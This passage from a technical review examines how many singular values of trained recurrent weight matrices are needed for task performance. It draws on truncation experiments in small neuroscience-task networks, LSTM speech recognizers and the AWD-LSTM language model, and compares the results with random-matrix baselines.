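- In the flip-flop task, pulses arrive on two channels, and the network has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on each.
- The Mante task presents two noisy signals with a context cue, and the network reports whether the relevant signal was positive or negative on average.
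- The Romo task presents two pulses separated by a delay, and the network reports which was larger.

They split the trained weights into the random starting matrix and the change, $W = W_0 + \Delta W$, and truncated only $\Delta W$. When $W_0$ was zero, the loss fell to about zero at rank 2 for the flip-flop task, 4 for the Mante task and 6 for the Romo task. For random starts, they defined a "functional rank" as the rank of $\Delta W$ at which the loss drops below 5 per cent of its initial value. It was between 2 and 10 on all three tasks. But $W_0$ dominated the full matrix $W$ unless the random start was weak.

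The random part was also useful. Networks with moderately strong initial random weights learned faster, and their weights changed less. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of $W_0$ after training but kept $\Delta W$, performance fell sharply except where the initial weights were very weak. The learned change evidently depends on the particular random weights present when training began. This violates the independence assumption in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's theory, and it means that removing $W_0$ would not leave a working network of rank 10.

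To explain the low rank, they analysed a linear network with a constant input along a vector $a$, an output read along a vector $b$, and a target $\hat z$. The state settles, and the output is $z = b^T(I-W)^{-1}a$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Gradient descent then changes the weights at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = (\hat z - z)\,(I-W^T)^{-1}\, b\, a^T\, (I-W^T)^{-1}$$

where $\tau$ is training time. The right-hand side is a number times a column times a row, so at every moment the correction has rank 1. The total change can exceed rank 1 only because the column and the row turn as $W$ changes. Starting from zero weights, they never leave the plane of $a$ and $b$, which limits the total change to rank 2.

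Starting from random weights $W_0$ multiplies both vectors by $(I-W_0^T)^{-1}$. The first correction still has rank 1, but its column and row depend on $W_0$, which is why shuffling does so much damage. To first order, training takes $(1-g^2)^2$ times as long as it does from zero weights, and the change in weights is $(1-g^2)$ times as large. At $g = 0.6$, these factors are 41 and 64 per cent.

The rank then stays low because training succeeds before the second singular value of the change catches up with the largest. At first, the largest grows in proportion to training time, while the second grows with the cube of training time. By their formulas, for a target of 0.5 and zero starting weights, the second singular value is about a fortieth of the first at the predicted end of training.

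It is less clear whether this explanation extends to language models. In a linear network that starts from zero, the number of input and output directions limits the rank of the change in the weights. This limit would be small for the three tasks, which have one to four inputs and one or two outputs. But a language model receives each word as a vector with hundreds of entries and chooses its output from thousands of words, so the same argument doesn't give a small limit.

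Schuessler and colleagues also tried one language task. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 256 units to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using 6,920 training sentences averaging about 20 words. They then truncated the recurrent weights of both layers and the input weights of the upper layer. A rank of 10 was enough to reach the final accuracy when they truncated only the change in the weights during training, but they needed more than half of the full rank to get close when they truncated the whole matrices.

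Of these experiments, this one is closest to a large language model, although its output, a single yes-or-no answer per sentence, is very narrow. A developer could store the low-rank change and the seed of the random number generator that produced $W_0$ in a tiny file, but running the model would still require the full matrix, so this would save little computation. An edit to the hidden state would also pass through the full matrix, including all the random directions.

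### Modular addition

In at least one small network, the whole recurrent matrix does have a low task-sufficient rank. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a plain recurrent network with 256 units to add two numbers modulo 113. The network reads the two numbers and an equals sign in sequence, then gives the answer. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered the rest correctly.

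The network solves the task by turning numbers into angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The trained network used six frequencies, and so 12 cosines and sines in total, and 12 singular values were enough in the input weights, the embedding of the numbers and the output layer.

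The network needed 32 of the recurrent matrix's 256 singular values for full accuracy. With only the other 224, accuracy fell to 0.885 per cent, or one in 113, which is chance level. Rangamani reports that the 32 make up 89.4 per cent of the "energy", but this figure sums the singular values without squaring them. By the same calculation, the top 32 of a random 256 by 256 matrix would hold about 25 per cent. The trained matrix is therefore far from its random baseline, unlike the matrices of Schuessler and colleagues.

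Weight decay is a plausible reason for the difference, though Rangamani leaves the cause open. He used weight decay and continued training for about 16,000 passes through the data after the test loss reached zero, which would have given the decay plenty of time to shrink whatever the task did not use. Truncation also does very little harm on this task, because the network reads only three items and applies its recurrent matrix to a nonzero state just twice, so small errors have almost no time to build up.

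Low rank did not make the recurrent directions easy to interpret, either. Rangamani found no clear match between the recurrent matrix's singular vectors and individual frequencies, although the output layer's singular vectors formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Cataloguing 32 directions by what each represents would probably require finding a better set of axes first.

### A task that depends on the weak directions

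In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (September 2026), Hawes and Nolan chose a task in which errors do accumulate. Their network controls a simulated animal that runs along a track 200 units long and has to stop between positions 95 and 105 for a reward. On half of the training trials, a cue marks the reward zone. On the others, the network can locate it only by adding up the animal's speed, which varies at random from step to step. Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks by reinforcement learning, kept those that learned the task well (about half), and studied one of these in detail, a plain network with 512 units.

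Its activity looked low-dimensional. The first two principal components traced a loop that corresponded to position on the track. When Hawes and Nolan fixed these two components at their values for the reward zone, the animal stopped everywhere, and when they fixed them at values for distant positions, it never stopped. Four components were enough to track location, but reliable performance required 15, and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. A component's share of the variance was a poor guide to its importance. The sixth accounted for only 4.1 per cent, but setting it to zero cut performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent.

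The recurrent weights had full rank. The first two singular values averaged 5.2 times the mean of the rest, compared with about 2.4 times for a random square matrix. If the other 510 singular values are spread like those of a random matrix, the top two account for only about 7 per cent of the energy, but they lower the stable rank from 128 before training to about 28.

Hawes and Nolan then truncated the matrix and ran the network. With five singular values, it earned more than 75 per cent of the reward, and the first stops on uncued trials fell in the right zone, but the animal also stopped far too often after the zone. Earning more than 99 per cent of the reward required a rank of at least 224. Performance was worse at unfamiliar speeds. At half the animal's usual speed, the rank-128 network earned nothing on uncued trials. At double speed, networks of rank 128 or lower still earned rewards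 but stopped in systematically wrong places.

To find out what the weaker directions contribute, Hawes and Nolan ran the network at a constant speed, changed the speed for a single step, and tracked the activity along the output directions of the two largest singular values. In the full network, the location estimate overshot or undershot, then returned to its expected value on the next step. When they cut the matrix to rank 2 just before that step, the error remained. Keeping four singular values reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224.

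They also rewrote the recurrent matrix in terms of its output directions, to see how activity along one direction affects activity along another at the next step. The two leading directions fed back strongly into themselves, and removing this feedback from either one reduced the uncued reward to zero. Each input they received from the weaker directions was small, but removing enough of these inputs also reduced the reward to zero. Removing the inputs to the weaker directions had almost no effect.

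In this network, the strong directions maintain the location estimate, and the weak ones determine whether an error in it lasts. Truncating the weak directions made an unwanted disturbance last longer. This is some evidence against the idea that a direction with a small singular value matters little for what the network remembers, though the disturbance came in through the speed input and the network had no gates.

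A second task gave a similar result. A context cue indicated which of five reward zones in a maze the animal had to find. The first two principal components accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in activity. At rank 64 the network collected its maximum reward, but it took inefficient routes, and its activity gave a poor estimate of location.

Hawes and Nolan see the weak directions as a mechanism for correcting errors. The experiments support this as a description of the trained network, but they don't establish that training built all 224 directions for that purpose. The weights started from PyTorch's default random values, and the whole matrix was truncated without retraining. In the film review LSTM, the same procedure gave a required rank of more than half the width, although a rank-10 change contained everything training had added. The track network may likewise have adapted to its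 initial random weights. Truncating only the change that training made to those weights would test this.

The figure of 224 also depends on keeping directions in order of singular value. Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, instead order the components of the weight matrix by how much removing each one alters the network's local dynamics. On several neuroscience tasks, a few of these operative dimensions were enough to preserve performance in networks whose weights looked high-dimensional. Hawes and Nolan cite this work among the analyses that led them to expect a low-rank explanation. The two results are compatible because a direction's singular value is an imperfect guide to how much the direction matters. Counting the track network's operative dimensions at unfamiliar speeds would be useful.

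### Fixed rank and proportional rank

The truncation results vary widely, even among networks of similar size:

| Task | Hidden units | What was truncated | Rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop, Mante, Romo | 256 | Change only | 2–10 | Loss below 5% of its initial value |
| Film reviews (LSTM) | 256 per layer | Change only | 10 | Final accuracy |
| Film reviews (LSTM) | 256 per layer | Whole matrix | Over 128 | Close to final accuracy |
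| Modular addition | 256 | Whole matrix | 32 | Full accuracy |
| Linear track | 512 | Whole matrix | 5 | Over 75% of reward |
| Linear track | 512 | Whole matrix | 224 | Over 99% of reward |

Applying any of these numbers to a larger network requires knowing how rank depends on width. A rank of 32 in a network with 256 units could be fixed by the task or could be an eighth of the width. At 4,096 units, the rank would be 32 in the first case and 512 in the second.

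Whether the rank stays fixed or grows in proportion to the width makes a large practical difference. The stacked recurrent matrix of an LSTM with 4,096 units has 67 million parameters. Factors of rank 32 would make it about 100 times smaller, whereas factors of rank 512 would make it 6.4 times smaller, the same saving that rank 32 gives at 256 units. "Low-rank at scale" is therefore a much stronger claim if the rank is fixed than if it is a small fraction of the width.

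Gu and colleagues measured the 99 per cent energy ranks of their angle-tracking networks at three widths:

| Hidden units | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 61 | 122 | 244 |
| GRU | 60–61 | 121 | 240–241 |
| Divisive normalization network | 17 | 23–24 | 35–38 |

The LSTM's rank is 95 per cent of its width each time, but this is so close to the random baseline that the rank may scale with width only because of the starting weights.

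The rank of the divisive normalization network roughly doubles when the width quadruples, so it is neither fixed nor proportional to width. Gu and colleagues describe this result as compression during training. However, the network's positive weights start out nearly equal, which makes it hard to compare with the LSTM. If the spread they give for these weights is a standard deviation, a single direction holds more than 99 per cent of the energy before training in the networks with 128 and 256 units, and training raised their rank from 1.

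They also trained 128-unit versions whose recurrent matrices were products of two factors, with rank limits of 8, 16, 24 and 32. On the angle task, the 99 per cent energy rank was about 3.5 to 4 at every limit, compared with 23 to 24 for the unrestricted network, and accuracy was only slightly worse. The same design can therefore do the same task at energy ranks that differ by a factor of six, so a measured rank partly reflects how the researchers set up the training.

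The change made by training can have a fixed rank even when the energy rank of the full matrix grows in proportion to the network's width. Schuessler and colleagues found that the size of the change, $\|\Delta W\|$, stays the same as the network gets wider, while the energy of the random initial weights grows as $g^2H$. If the change has an energy of 4 and $g$ is 0.9, its energy is about 2 per cent of that of the initial weights at 256 units and about 0.1 per cent at 4,096 units. The energy rank of the full matrix then approaches its random baseline, which is proportional to the width, even if the change has rank 10 at every width.

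The evidence that functional rank stays fixed comes from experiments that hold the task constant. Schuessler and colleagues chose 256 units because, at that size, width no longer affected the course of learning on their tasks. But developers of language models usually enlarge a model so that it can learn more. If each additional thing the model learns requires another direction, as each stored item does in a Hopfield network, the rank will rise with model size even though no single task requires the higher rank. Determining whether rank stays fixed or rises would require truncation tests at several widths, with the same data and the same allowed loss of performance, and separate results for the full matrix and for its change since initialization.

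## Measured spectra in trained speech recognition models

Some of the best evidence on larger recurrent matrices comes from speech recognition. Engineers who truncated recognizers to fit on a phone had to choose a rank for every layer, and a few published those ranks with the resulting errors.

### Five LSTM layers at Google

Prabhavalkar, Alsharif and colleagues (2016) report the most complete set of ranks in *On the Compression of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their recognizer has five LSTM layers of 500 cells each. Every 30 milliseconds it receives a description of the sound and outputs probabilities for 41 phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and for a "blank" used when the current phoneme is unclear. A separate language model helps turn the phonemes into words. The researchers trained the network on about 3 million voice-search recordings, some 2,000 hours of speech, with 20 artificially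 noisy versions of each, and tested it on dictation.

The hidden state of each layer goes to two places. It returns to the same layer at the next step through the recurrent weights $W_h$, and it goes up to the next layer through that layer's input weights $W_x$. Both matrices are 2,000 by 500, except at the top, where $W_x$ leads to the small output layer. Prabhavalkar and colleagues compressed the two together:

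1. They computed the singular value decomposition of the stacked $W_h$ and kept the $r$ largest singular values.
2. They wrote the result as $W_h \approx Z_h P$. The $r$ rows of $P$ are the input directions of those singular values, and $Z_h$ contains the output directions multiplied by the singular values.
3. They kept $P$ fixed and chose $Z_x$ to make $Z_x P$ as close as possible to $W_x$, measured by the sum of squared differences.
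4. They put the factors into the network and fine-tuned all of it.

The compressed layer computes the $r$ numbers $P h_t$ once and sends them to both the next time step and the layer above. Since the rows of $P$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the solution in step 3 is $Z_x = W_x P^T$, which keeps the part of $W_x$ that responds to the $r$ chosen directions. $W_h$ alone determines those directions, so if the layer above depends on a direction that the recurrent weights barely use, this method discards it, and only fine-tuning can compensate for the loss. The error rates therefore don't isolate the effect of truncating $W_h$.

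Prabhavalkar and colleagues set the ranks by fixing one share of the energy for all five layers and choosing, in each layer, the largest rank that kept no more than that share. This is one less than the energy rank, but the difference hardly matters because the published ranks are all multiples of five and so presumably rounded. The uncompressed network had 9.7 million parameters and a word error rate of 12.4 per cent.

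| Share of energy (per cent) | Ranks, layers 1 to 5 | Random 2,000 × 500 | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 350, 375, 395, 405, 410 | 430 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| 90 | 270, 305, 335, 345, 350 | 381 | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 175, 215, 245, 260, 265 | 305 | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| 70 | 120, 150, 180, 195, 200 | 245 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| 60 | 80, 105, 130, 145, 150 | 196 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
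| 50 | 50, 70, 90, 100, 110 | 153 | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 30, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 115 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

The error rate barely changes until the ranks fall below 120 in the first layer and 200 in the fifth. With half the energy kept, and ranks of 50 to 110, it is 6 per cent higher in relative terms, and with 40 per cent kept it is 16 per cent higher. All these error rates were measured after fine-tuning, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues found necessary for good performance, especially at high compression. The table therefore shows how many directions are enough for a retrained network, and the original network may have used far more.

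McGraw, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Speech Recognition on Mobile Devices*, put a network of the same design on a phone. They used rank 100 in the first four layers and 200 in the fifth, which reduced the network to 3 million parameters. The error rate was 15.1 per cent before compression and 14.8 per cent after compression and retraining. Further training on dictation lowered it to 12.9 per cent. The network in the 60 per cent row of the table has the same error rate and almost the same size, but quite different ranks. The exact division of rank among the layers may therefore not matter very much, although Prabhavalkar and colleagues found in pilot experiments that equal shares of energy worked better than equal ranks for the same total size.

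### Comparison with a random matrix

The random column in the table gives the values that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for a random matrix of the same shape as the recurrent stack. The paper has no such baseline. In every trained layer, fewer directions hold each share of the energy than in the random matrix. In the first layer, 50 directions hold half the energy, compared with 153 in the random matrix. The fifth layer is much closer to random, with 110 directions holding half the energy and 350 holding 90 per cent, compared with 381 for 90 per cent in the random matrix.

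The difference is largest at low shares. The first layer's rank is 81 per cent of the random value at a share of 95 per cent, but only 26 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. This pattern would appear if training had strengthened some directions in the matrix and left many others near their starting values.

The table also implies an upper limit on the stable rank. If 30 directions hold 40 per cent of the first layer's energy, the largest must hold at least a thirtieth of that 40 per cent, so the stable rank is at most about 75. The limit for the fifth layer is about 190. A random matrix of this shape has a stable rank of 222.

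The concentration of energy in the first layer extends well beyond the top 30 directions. If training had strengthened only those 30 and left the other 470 random, reaching 90 per cent of the energy would take about 340 directions, but the trained layer needs only 270. A catalogue of the directions that matter in this network would probably have a hundred or more entries per layer.

The baseline is uncertain because Prabhavalkar and colleagues don't state how they initialized the weights, and they published only the shares, not the singular values. In *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2015), Sak, Senior and colleagues trained Google networks with the same five layers of 500 cells, and drew every weight uniformly between −0.04 and 0.04. If the compressed network was initialized the same way, the random column is the right comparison, and the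 network's recurrent stacks started with singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5. The trained singular values would then show whether the weak directions had moved at all.

Unequal gates are the more serious problem. If one gate's weights are much larger than the rest, a random matrix needs only 255 directions for 90 per cent of its energy and 91 for half. The fourth and fifth layers need more directions than this in both cases, so a difference in size between the gates could, in principle, explain their whole gap from the random values. The difference would have to be extreme to do so, and more likely it explains part of the gap. It could not account for the first layer, which needs only 50 directions for half its energy. A shuffled baseline would settle how much the gates contribute, but computing it requires the trained weights.

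### A penalty on the sum of the singular values

In *Trace Norm Regularization and Faster Inference for Embedded Speech Recognition RNNs*, Kliegl, Goyal and colleagues at Baidu (2017) tried to concentrate the singular values during training so that truncation would lose less. Their test network has three GRU layers of 768, 1,024 and 1,280 units, followed by an ordinary layer of 1,536 units. They trained it on the Wall Street Journal corpus, about 80 hours of speech, and scored it by character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The reset gate in the GRU layers acts after the multiplication by the recurrent weights, so the rank of the stacked recurrent weights has a clear meaning.

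The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Adding $\lambda \sum_i \sigma_i$ to the training loss pulls every nonzero singular value towards zero with the same force $\lambda$, so a singular value stays above zero only if increasing it reduces the original loss at a rate of at least $\lambda$. The usual alternative, $\ell^2$ regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared singular values and, like ordinary weight decay, pulls less on small singular values than on large ones.

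Computing the trace norm and its gradient directly would be too slow for a large network. Kliegl and colleagues relied on a known identity to avoid this:

$$\sum_i \sigma_i(W) = \min_{UV = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|U\|^2 + \|V\|^2\right)$$

where $\|U\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $U$. The idea is easiest to see when $W$ is a single positive number, such as 9. Writing it as 9 times 1 costs $\tfrac12(81 + 1) = 41$, while writing it as 3 times 3 costs $\tfrac12(9+9) = 9$. In general, $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is never less than $ab$, and the two are equal when $a = b$. For a matrix, the cheapest factorization likewise gives each factor the square root of every singular value, and the total cost is the sum of the singular values.

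So they replaced each large matrix $W$ with a product $UV$ and applied the ordinary squared penalty to $U$ and $V$. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the one with the trace norm penalty on $W$. At this stage the factors are wide enough to represent a matrix of full rank, so the penalty alone determines how low the effective rank becomes. The factorization makes the network larger during training, with 29.8 million parameters instead of 21.7 million.

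To measure the effect, Kliegl and colleagues defined the trace norm coefficient

$$\nu(W) = \frac{\dfrac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} - 1}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

where $d$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix. It is 0 for a matrix of rank 1 and 1 when all singular values are equal. The earlier spectrum with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a coefficient of 0.75. For a random matrix with the shape of the third layer's recurrent stack, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 0.95.

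Kliegl and colleagues trained networks with each penalty at many strengths, searching equally thoroughly for good settings of both. The trace norm penalty reduced the coefficient much more than the $\ell^2$ penalty did. A very strong $\ell^2$ penalty also produced low coefficients, but with a relatively high error rate. For each trained network, they also plotted the 90 per cent energy rank of the third layer's weights against the character error rate. At a given error rate, both the recurrent and the input weights had a much lower rank in networks trained with the trace norm penalty than in those trained with the $\ell^2$ penalty. A few $\ell^2$ networks also reached low ranks, but only with relatively high errors and only in some of the matrices. The plots for the other layers were similar.

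The measured rank of a recurrent matrix reflects the training recipe as well as the task, since two networks can make about the same number of errors on the same recordings while one has a much lower energy rank. With a different penalty, Google's five layers might also have had lower ranks at the same error rate. The modified weight decay of Andriianov and colleagues later had a similar effect in transformers.

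Kliegl and colleagues took the three best networks of each kind, all with character error rates below 6.8 per cent, truncated them to various sizes, and retrained them without any penalty. Despite the difference in rank, the best small networks were about equally accurate for their size whichever penalty had come first. Retraining evidently let the $\ell^2$ networks work with far fewer directions than one would expect from their energy ranks. The trace norm networks did have an advantage when truncation came early, after 15 passes through the data. Their error hardly changed at truncation, while the error of the $\ell^2$ networks jumped before recovering. In these experiments, the spectrum predicted the immediate damage from truncation better than it predicted the size of a good retrained model.

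Before they developed the trace norm method, Kliegl and colleagues applied similar low-rank factorizations to production models already trained on more than 10,000 hours of speech. The part of the recognizer that processes sound shrank almost eightfold, from 115.5 million parameters to 14.9 million, without a penalty designed to lower the rank. The word error rate rose from 8.78 to 9.25 per cent, a relative increase of about 5 per cent. A smaller version with 10.9 million parameters had an error rate of 9.80 per cent. These parameter counts cover all the layers, so they don't give a rank for the recurrent weights.

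The recurrent weights were also harder to train in factored form. On large data sets, Kliegl and colleagues could train the factors of the input weights from scratch, but they had to initialize the recurrent factors from an already trained matrix or use a much lower learning rate. McGraw and colleagues at Google similarly found that random initialization was not good enough for a narrow projection. A network may therefore need many directions during training even if it can do without most of them afterwards.

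### The effect of retraining

Later work on wider speech models shows the importance of retraining. Xu, Lee and Steele, in *PSVD*, truncated a public recognizer without retraining it. Its encoder, the part that processes the sound, has five LSTM layers of 1,024 units. They kept the same number of singular values in the input and recurrent stacks of every layer. Mehrotra, Dudziak and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Compression of End-to-End ASR Model using AutoML*, used a Samsung recognizer with six encoder layers of the same width. They truncated the network in several rounds, using an automated search to choose the rank of each matrix and retraining after each round. Both groups used LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings.

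| Source | Singular values kept, of 1,024 | Retraining | Word error rate, before and after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 410 | None | 7.45, 9.26 |
| Xu and colleagues | 205 | None | 7.45, 14.95 |
| Xu and colleagues | 102 | None | 7.45, 35.11 |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 63–105 (recurrent weights) | Repeated | 8.32, 8.24 |

At a rank of about 100, the model that was not retrained is nearly useless, while the retrained model is as good as before. The models have different designs and were tested on different recordings, but these differences are very unlikely to explain such a gap. The results without retraining are the relevant ones for editing the hidden state of an existing model, and they suggest that the model uses several hundred directions per layer. The low ranks after retraining show that a different set of weights can do the same job with fewer directions.

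The method of retraining also affects the error rate. When Mehrotra and colleagues reduced the original network to its final ranks in a single step and retrained it in factored form, the error rate was 9.17 per cent. When they returned to full matrices between truncations, with the same final ranks and the same amount of retraining, it was 8.19 per cent. The rank sufficient for the task, here 63 to 105, therefore depends on the task, the network and the retraining schedule.

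Dudziak, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2019), in *ShrinkML*, had tried both approaches on an earlier version of the Samsung recognizer. Without retraining, a careful search for the best ranks reduced the computation by a factor of about 1.2 while the error rate rose from 8.29 to 8.34 per cent. With retraining, they could reduce it by a factor of about 3 without loss. If every stacked LSTM matrix contributed equally, these factors would correspond to ranks of about 680 and 270 out of 1,024. (They also describe their choice of rank in terms of "energy", but sum the singular values without squaring them, so their shares are not comparable with Google's.)

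An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests why truncating recurrent weights can do so much damage. They truncated only the first encoder layer, to a tenth of its singular values, which raised the error rate to 12.48 per cent. They then used a small sample of recordings to fit a linear correction that brought a truncated matrix's output closer to the original's. After three rounds, correcting the recurrent weights reduced the error rate to 9.65 per cent, while correcting the input weights reduced it only to 11.78 per cent. They attribute the difference to errors from the recurrent weights, which build up over the sequence, whereas the first layer's input comes directly from the sound and contains no earlier error.

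### Width, depth and gates

The Samsung ranks are weak evidence that retrained speech models don't need more rank just because their layers are wider. Google's network, with 500 units per layer, needed ranks of 120 to 200 to stay within 2 per cent of its original error rate. If rank were proportional to width, a network with 1,024 units would need about 250 to 400, but Mehrotra and colleagues used 63 to 105. The evidence is weak because the Samsung network had a different task and went through more elaborate retraining, and nobody varied the width while holding everything else constant.

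Google's ranks rise steadily from the first layer to the fifth. Across several data sets and designs, Kliegl and colleagues noticed that they could narrow the recurrent layers near the input without losing much accuracy, so they gave their three GRU layers increasing widths. In the Samsung encoder of Dudziak and colleagues, by contrast, the recurrent ranks from bottom to top are 105, 85, 63, 81, 103 and 82, with no upward trend. These ranks came from a random search with only five options per matrix in each round, so differences of 20 or so may mean little. The encoder also merges neighbouring time steps between its lower layers, which changes what each layer has to retain. Lower rank near the input is a real pattern in Google's network but may not be a general rule.

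Both Xu and colleagues and Kliegl and colleagues got better results by truncating the stacked gates together than by truncating each gate separately. With separate truncation, the Baidu network had 16.4 million parameters and a character error rate of 10.1 per cent. With one factorization shared by the recurrent gates and another by the input gates, it had 13.7 million parameters and an error rate of 9.7 per cent. Random gates would not show this advantage. An LSTM stack truncated to 20 per cent of its width takes as much storage as four separate gates truncated to 12.5 per cent each, but with random weights the stack would keep slightly less of the energy, 36 per cent against 38. Trained gates therefore seem to respond to overlapping sets of directions, so a researcher could make one list of directions per layer instead of four.

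### The shortage of later spectra

Few spectra of recurrent weights in large speech models have appeared since, partly because engineers began to build the rank restriction into the network. In *Compression of End-to-End Models*, for example, Pang, Sainath and colleagues put a narrow projection into the LSTM layers of a later Google recognizer and chose its width by experiment, which leaves no unrestricted recurrent matrix to measure. *Attention based on-device streaming speech recognition with large speech corpus* (2020) does start from truncated singular value decompositions, but uses them for compression and notes that good weights are hard to find when the compression is strong.

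Published spectra of the recurrent weights seem to be even rarer for translation models, if any exist. Researchers who compressed these models mostly used methods that don't require spectra. *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning* (2016) distinguishes the recurrent weights of an LSTM from its input weights, but studies them by removing individual weights. *Unfolding and Shrinking Neural Machine Translation Ensembles* (2017) applies singular value decomposition to the non-recurrent linear embedding layers. *Training Neural Machine Translation (NMT) Models using Tensor Train Decomposition on TensorFlow* (2019) uses low-rank factors from the start of training. The much more recent spectra from Gu and colleagues describe only small angle-tracking networks. The ranks that Google published in 2016 are still the most detailed evidence for a large LSTM trained on real speech,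 and they describe a single network.

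## Cutting the rank of recurrent weights in trained language models

The main truncation results for language models come from Winata and colleagues. They reduce the rank of the recurrent weights and the input weights separately, which the Google speech experiments did not do, and they report scores with and without further training.

### Truncating the AWD-LSTM

*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) introduced the AWD-LSTM, which had the best published perplexity at the time on two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Penn Treebank contains about a million words of newspaper text, with a vocabulary of 10,000. WikiText-2 contains about twice as much text, taken from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of more than 30,000.

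The model has three LSTM layers and represents each word as a vector of 400 numbers. The first two layers have 1,150 units each. The third has 400 because the model reuses the word vectors as its output weights, so the sizes must match. The stacked recurrent matrices are therefore 4,600 by 1,150 in the first two layers and 1,600 by 400 in the third. Limiting the rank to 400 cuts the first two matrices to about a third of their maximum rank and leaves the third unchanged.

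Winata and colleagues compared truncation with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero until the matrix has as many nonzero weights as the low-rank factors would. The test perplexities on Penn Treebank were:

| Weights cut | Rank | Truncated | Truncated, then fine-tuned | Pruned | Pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Recurrent | 400 | 59.34 | 57.81 | 59.47 | 57.19 |
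| Recurrent | 10 | 78.07 | 58.18 | 83.62 | 57.94 |
| Input | 400 | 60.59 | 58.04 | 59.62 | 57.65 |
| Input | 10 | 462.19 | 88.12 | 676.76 | 82.23 |

Without fine-tuning, cutting the rank to 400 raises the perplexity by 1.8 per cent, and cutting it to 10 raises it by 34 per cent. Even so, the rank-10 model's perplexity of 78.07 is about the same as the 78.4 of a large LSTM from 2014 with 66 million parameters.

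Winata and colleagues describe the fine-tuned rank-10 model as a small improvement on the original, but they compare it with the original's score before fine-tuning, 58.3. The fair comparison is with the original's score after fine-tuning, 57.3, which makes the rank-10 model 1.5 per cent worse. That is still a very good result for a model that has lost 99 per cent of the directions in its two large recurrent matrices.

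The pattern is similar on WikiText-2, for which no fine-tuning is reported. Cutting the recurrent weights to rank 400 raised perplexity from 65.67 to 66.1, and cutting them to rank 10 raised it to 99.92. Cutting the input weights to rank 10 raised it to 443.49.

By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the 400 largest singular values of a random 4,600 by 1,150 matrix hold about 55 per cent of its energy, and the ten largest hold about 2 per cent. If the trained matrices had random spectra, the rank-400 truncation would have had an error two thirds as large as the matrix itself. Perplexity hardly changed, so either the trained spectra are more concentrated than random ones or the model doesn't depend much on a large part of $W_h$, but we can't tell which from perplexity alone.

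The layer sizes above give 24.2 million parameters for the full model, in line with the paper's figure of 24 million, and they also fit its counts for three of the four cuts. But cutting $W_h$ to rank 10 should leave about 13 million parameters, while the paper gives 9 million. That entry probably omits the 4 million parameters of the word vectors, since leaving them out gives 9.1 million. The WikiText-2 table repeats the Penn Treebank counts, although the larger vocabulary brings that model to 33 million parameters.

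The ranks very likely refer to the stacked matrix, although the text describes a decomposition "for each gate". When $W_h$ has rank 400, decomposing the stacked matrix leaves 18 million parameters, which matches the table, while decomposing each gate separately would leave about 21 million.

### Input weights and the nuclear norm

At rank 10, cutting the input weights does far more damage than cutting the recurrent weights. Winata and colleagues propose that this is because $W_h$ is inherently closer to low rank. A simpler explanation is that each layer receives the current word only through $W_x$, so at rank 10 it has to identify one of 10,000 words from ten numbers. Information about earlier words can also pass through the cell state, which bypasses $W_h$. The same loss of rank would therefore do more harm in $W_x$ even if the two matrices had identical spectra.

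The comparison between recurrent and input weights is fairer at rank 400. A cut to that rank leaves the first layer's input matrix (4,600 by 400) and the third layer's recurrent matrix unchanged, so in both cases it affects only two matrices, each of which could have had rank 1,150. Perplexity rises by 1.0 when the recurrent weights are cut and by 2.3 when the input weights are cut, a much smaller gap than at rank 10.

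Their direct evidence for low rank is the nuclear norm, or trace norm, which is the sum of the singular values. On Penn Treebank it was twice as large for the input weights as for the recurrent weights. But doubling every entry of a matrix doubles this norm without changing the effective rank. The norm also depends on shape. A random 4,600 by 1,150 matrix has a nuclear norm about 2.8 times that of a random 4,600 by 400 matrix with entries of the same size, although neither has any low-rank structure. The factor of two could come from larger input weights, a more uneven spectrum in $W_h$, or both. The trace norm coefficient of Kliegl and colleagues would have removed the effect of scale.

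They also found that truncating $W_h$ to rank 10 hardly lowered its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, whereas the same truncation would lower the norm of a random stack by more than 80 per cent. Pruning hardly lowered the norm either, and their heat maps show a line of large weights in $W_h$. These results suggest that a few large weights account for much of the norm, and that both methods keep them.

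Pruning also weakens the case for low rank in particular. To match rank 10, it kept about 1.1 per cent of the weights in the large recurrent matrices, or 50 per column on average. If these were scattered at random, the pruned matrix would almost certainly have full rank, yet after fine-tuning it did slightly better than the truncated one. The AWD-LSTM can evidently recover from the loss of most of $W_h$ in more than one way. (If the surviving weights lie mostly in a few columns, the pruned matrix may have a low rank too. The published results don't show whether they do.)

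### How training prepared the model for truncation

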